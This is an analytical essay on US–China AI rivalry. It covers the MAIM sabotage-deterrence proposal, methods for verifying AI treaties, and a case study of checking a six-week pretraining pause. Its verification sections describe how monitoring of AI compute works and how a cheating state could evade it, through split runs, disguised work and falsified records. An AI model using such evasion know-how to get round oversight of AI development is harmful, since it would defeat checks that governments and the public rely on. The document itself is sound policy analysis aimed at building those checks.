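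The size of the lead depends on what is measured. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open models in hacking and other cyber skills but trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. The comparison of Horinger with Colossus 2 suggests a much larger gap in hardware.

Outsiders can compare only the models they can test. If American companies are holding back their strongest models and Chinese companies are not, the American lead is larger than the public scores suggest. If a Chinese company is also keeping a strong model secret, the lead could be smaller.

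People also disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Wildeford and Delaney see the small gap as a reason to doubt that either country will dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a short lead could become overwhelming once AI systems are doing AI research by themselves.

It is hard to tell which country is ahead in AI by counting chips, because software efficiency also matters. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a six-month lead in software is equivalent to having 3.2 times as many chips (the square root of 10). If it improves threefold a year, the same lead is equivalent to having only 1.7 times as many. A country with 2.5 times as many chips as its rival, but software six months behind, would therefore be behind at the faster rate and ahead at the slower one. Two analysts who agree on the chip counts and the software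 gap could still disagree about which country is ahead if they assume different rates of improvement.

Photographs of Soviet bases could largely settle the missile gap argument in 1961 because it was about the number of missiles. Satellites could similarly refute a claim that China had secretly built ten sites the size of Colossus 2, but not a claim that it had discovered a much better way to train models. Belief in an AI gap based on the second kind of claim might therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did, and frighten a government into racing against a programme that did not exist. DeepSeek's success shows that a government could also underestimate a rival.

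### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a plan under which misjudging a rival would be especially dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces or develop weapons they could not match. The three expect other powers to sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it succeeds.

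They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it is complete. A state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or attack other targets only if those failed. This threat should deter each government from a reckless race.

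Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Their plan requires rivals to notice a recursion in time to interrupt it. They compare this mutual observation to Open Skies.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a state towards less dangerous methods, and that protecting its data centres would take money and time. Their answer is reasonable if states can tell which methods are more dangerous.

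### Would rivals see it in time?

Arnold doubts that chip counts would reveal what an AI system can do. He imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage based on this mistake might then start a war. He also imagines the opposite error, in which American spies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

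A state might act on weaker evidence when the stakes are higher. Suppose that being dominated by a rival would be nine times as bad as attacking one needlessly, and that an attack would certainly work. If p is the probability that the rival is about to succeed, attacking does less expected harm when 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10 percent. If domination would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A government that believed the more extreme claims about superintelligence might attack even though it thought the rival was probably not about to succeed.

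Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but argue that it would do so in any race for superintelligence. They see MAIM as a way to manage this existing danger through known steps of escalation and talks about what each side would not tolerate. Their point about the danger is fair, but a government told to prepare for sabotage may become quicker to use it, and MAIM's benefits still depend on telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

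A recursion may be hard to recognise even from inside a company. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Human researchers may gradually hand over their work in this way, with no particular day on which AI takes over. MIRI calls this the problem of "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney, because no single step seems worth a war. From outside, thousands of AI agents improving the next model would look the same as thousands writing software for customers.

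Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed.

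Speed is another point of dispute. If a rival needed two months to notice and confirm a recursion and another month to act, it would have time to interrupt one that took a year but not one that took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Since no one has observed a full recursion, a government would have to plan without knowing who was right.

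The threat of sabotage is also meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with espionage, since security at most AI laboratories is lax. Arnold agrees about Western laboratories but thinks Chinese ones are much harder to infiltrate, so the two countries might not be able to monitor each other equally well. Lax security also lets rivals steal the models they are watching, and a company that protects its weights better will probably be harder to monitor too.

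Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but they show how many things would have to go as the theory expects.

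### Data centres as targets

A map of large data centres is also a list of targets. Soviet officials once made the same complaint about photographs of their missile bases. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the data centres' vulnerability to attack as useful. They want countries to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because satellites would easily find the site and rivals could attack it.

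Many sites serve several customers, so an attack meant to stop one project could also shut down unrelated services. An attacker that did not know who was renting the chips might hit the wrong company.

Fear of attack could also make data centres harder to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja think current ones are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and they urge states not to protect them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney describe the alternative, in which the United States hardens its sites, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. A government that did this would remove the visibility MAIM depends on. Developers might also respond by spreading training across many smaller sites.

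Some RAND researchers want to make attacks less worthwhile instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. They draw on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as second-strike forces. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes both resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

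MIRI would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres. Rivals could monitor either far more easily than the start of a recursion. The serious drawback is that a limit on chips would restrict running useful models as well as training dangerous ones, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

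## What would have to be added to satellites to verify an AI agreement?

Governments could agree to limit the size of training runs, pause the training of new models, ban undeclared data centres, or restrict how companies use their most capable models. Satellites would help most with a ban on undeclared data centres, because a large one is hard to build out of sight. To verify the other rules, a state would need to know what the chips are calculating, which it can seldom learn without the other side's help.

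The rules would need exact wording. A limit might forbid any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a pause might forbid all large runs between two dates. A rule on use might require developers, before releasing a model, to test whether it could help someone build weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers made their declared models as they say they did, and that the models pass the required tests. They must also confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Satellites mainly help to find hidden data centres, and even there the researchers treat them as a supplement to other methods.

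### Proposals since 2024

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, sorted by how much cooperation they require. Five need no permission from the suspected country: remote sensing (including satellites), whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three need access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two need chips that report their location or send an alert when somebody uses them for a forbidden purpose. To detect an illegal training run, inspectors at a data centre would probably also need chips that record their own activity.

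Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments badly want an agreement but that a rich state may still try to cheat. It proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

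A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different machine, so chips would probably need better protection than they have now.

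They also propose limiting how fast data can move in and out of a small group of chips, for example 128, which would not require inspectors to see any code. Chips training a large model together have to exchange enormous updates, while chips answering questions mostly send and receive text. Suppose a model has a trillion two-byte weights and each update is as large as the model. Sending one update over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take 23 days, but the same link could carry far more text than 128 chips would write. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

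Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself. One uses security features inside AI chips to record what the chips do. Another uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. A third combines sensors, such as power meters, with re-running part of the declared work to see whether the results match. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

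Suppose each of the six layers would miss a violation half the time. If their failures were independent, all six would miss it 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶). But a government that kept its staff loyal and silent might defeat all three layers that depend on people. If those three always failed together, the figure would rise to about 6 percent (0.5⁴).

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can split training among small data centres with little loss, software improves quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for work that a treaty might have to cover. Its design has two main parts. Monitoring devices in each data centre would record what the chips there do, and a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together, would check the records.

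The designs share many components, and some of these are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Expected time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Inspectors and cameras | Permission to enter | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
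| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Ordinary network equipment and power meters | Devices that both sides trust | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | A design concept | A tested, tamper-proof version | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Security features on some leading chips | Features that a rival could trust | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
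| Rules on all data-centre computing | Some of the parts above | A neutral data centre, and devices at every site | Up to five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates count from the start of a serious effort, so they do not predict a date. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. On 24 November 2026 a group of American, Chinese and European researchers still thought the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also called for the United States and China to find ways of doing this research that both could trust.

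### Checking a six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

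No treaty required this delay, but a future one might require something similar. Suppose a Chinese official wanted to know whether it was real.

Satellite images and electricity records would be almost useless, because Anthropic's other research and its work for customers kept the chips busy during the delay. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what a chip is doing from its power use if a state was trying to disguise the work, though inspectors might be able to if they could see the code temporarily.

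Sales records could show whether Anthropic had acquired many more chips, but not whether it was using them for a new training run. Inspectors at the data centres could confirm the number of chips and look for undeclared ones. They would need records of the computation to find out what the chips were doing.

With such records, inspectors could try to show that too little computing time was left over for a secret run, a method called compute accounting. Suppose the agreement banned any run of more than 10²⁶ calculations during the six weeks. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle has computing capacity equal to about 818,000 H100s, or 825 million chip-hours over six weeks (1,008 hours). A banned run at 40 percent of the chips' top speed would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 percent of the site's time.

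If Anthropic had a second site of the same size and could split the run between the two, they would have to account for 96 percent. Idle time would count as unexplained unless a sensor showed that the chips were idle.

The records could be false, so inspectors might re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers they trusted. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A cheater might prepare code and data that passed these checks while hiding other work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem. Any recording devices would also have to be running before the delay began.

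Staff interviews need less equipment. Inspectors could question engineers separately about which jobs ran in November and December and look for inconsistencies. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader thought an employee would expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. That is plausible for Anthropic, whose staff can talk to journalists, but less so for a secret state project.

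Another reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and moved on to later training stages as part of its normal cycle. Complete records could show that no large pretraining run took place before January, but not that Anthropic would otherwise have started one. An agreement would be easier to check if it banned certain runs between fixed dates instead of requiring a company to delay its plans.

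### Rules that matter more and show less

The delay may also have slowed progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project reports that the group's model estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

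His group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new, much more capable model to improve future models. Amodei proposes a legally required period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland's group projects that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two-month figure assumes that the waiting period applies to every model improvement.

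To check a waiting period, an outsider would need to know which model the company's researchers and their AI agents were using each day. That is even harder to see from outside than a large training run. If the forecasts are roughly right, the waiting period is the rule that would slow AI research more, but satellites are less useful for checking it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's who assess whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. An evaluator could probably confirm both the delay and the waiting period in an afternoon. But the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an evaluator admitted by an American company, and the US government would be very unlikely to give a Chinese official the same access.

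### How to prove something without revealing it

Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off is especially severe for AI, because inspectors might copy a model's weights, learn how a company trained it, or discover that the same data centre served an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive facilities so that inspectors would see less.

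Cryptography offers a partial solution. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. Two rivals could then check each other's compliance without handing over their models.

The Oxford design would do this with commitments. When a company trained a model, the monitoring equipment would calculate a short string of characters from the data, code and weights, and send only that string to the other country. The same files always produce the same string, and finding different files that produce it is practically impossible.

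Later the company would load the files into the neutral data centre, which would recalculate the string. A match would show that these were the original files. The data centre would then run the agreed checks and release only the results, such as whether the run stayed below the limit.

Either AI chips or devices in the network could produce the commitments. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip works on it and can certify which program ran. Network devices could make commitments about all the data passing through them. This approach needs more development but relies less on the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses network taps in this way, to avoid needing chips that both countries trust.

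A cryptographic commitment can show that nobody changed the files, but not that the company declared all of them. A secret run on unmonitored equipment would leave no string to compare. Inspectors would therefore still need to examine the hardware and look for hidden chips.

A yes-or-no answer also reveals some information. One answer is far too little to reconstruct a model, but 20 answers can pick out one number from a million, because each well-chosen question halves the possibilities (2²⁰ is about a million). Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on a limited set of questions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls this "structured transparency", in which the parties specify a few claims to check and withhold everything else. Even one answer could be sensitive, such as whether a model could break into military computers.

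The two countries would also disagree about whether to keep the tests secret. The country running them would want secrecy so that developers could not train a model to pass. The country whose model was being tested would want to read them first, in case they contained a hidden way of extracting its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a secret test does only what its owner claims, but they accept that such proofs may never be perfect.

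### What warhead inspections can teach

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check weapons without learning secret details about them. The sensor at Votkinsk and the warhead covers used under New START protected those details, but neither could prove that an object was a genuine warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in the journal Nature. Inspectors would first choose a warhead they had good reason to think was real, such as one from a deployed missile, and then compare others with it by passing neutrons through them. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The host secretly sets that detector to start at 700, so a real warhead brings it to 1,000. The host does the same for every detector, and each reads about 1,000 if the two warheads match.

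The inspectors see only a set of nearly equal numbers, from which they learn nothing about the design. They also choose at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so a host that set some detectors falsely to hide a fake warhead would run a high risk of spoiling the reading for the real one.

The proposal shows that inspectors can usefully check an object without exposing it, but AI models are harder to compare than warheads. A warhead stays much the same for years, and a real one can serve as the standard, whereas developers change their models constantly and have no model that everyone accepts as safe. Inspectors could confirm that a model was the one the company had tested last month, but they would still need another way to decide whether it was dangerous.

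### Doubts about trust and timing

Some people doubt whether a rival would join an agreement at all. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, who was unsure whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. "If we take a pause," he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" The article argues that a deal can succeed only if each country can confirm that the others are keeping it. Such checks address the fear of secret cheating, but not the possibility that China would openly refuse.

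Even governments that wanted a deal might distrust the equipment. China would have to rely partly on reports from American-designed chips, and the United States on reports from Chinese ones. Harack and colleagues concede that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They therefore propose putting much of the monitoring in simpler devices, which the two countries could make together in older factories or test for hidden functions. This works well for power meters and network taps, but less well for the first version of their plan, which relies on security features in the AI chips themselves.

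Timing may be a greater difficulty. Soviet cheating was easier to catch in time to respond because silos took so long to build. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 H100 chips only about a month. Inspectors who checked the records every three months could arrive after a company had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Some proposals include tests to confirm that a computer has erased certain files, but these cannot rule out other copies.

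A cheating state might build undeclared capacity, spread a banned training run among small sites, or disguise it as permitted work. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to runs that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most small companies and universities. Harack and colleagues would cover smaller data centres too, because they expect developers to get better at splitting up training. Broader coverage would make cheating harder but would send inspectors into far more buildings.

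Both groups also accept that states could abuse verification. Devices that monitor chips could help a government control what its own citizens compute, particularly if it could also use them to shut the chips down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Finally, better sensors would not settle which limits governments should set, because a rule can be fully verifiable and still fail to prevent the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model stayed below a training limit or a certain test score does not prove that it is safe. Scher and Thiergart chose a limit on pretraining partly because it is easy to define, and admit that agreements may also need to cover later training and the use of finished models.

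### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Official steps so far have concerned talks and warnings. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Later that month the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council.

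The channel resembles the notifications under START I, but without inspectors or an agreed list of what to report. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each country would decide for itself whether to report an incident. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had already warned that AI developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks, and the same is true of governments' reports.

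Bessent also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could later help them agree on what a test result means. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

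After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also be unusually hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI weapons as barely verifiable now, and only somewhat more so after five years of work, because armies would have to let a rival examine their weapons' software.

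A full treaty does not seem close. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a looser arrangement to develop over at least one or two years, with technical exchanges between experts and political supervision by both governments. It also points to an obstacle in Beijing, where many agencies have a say over AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.
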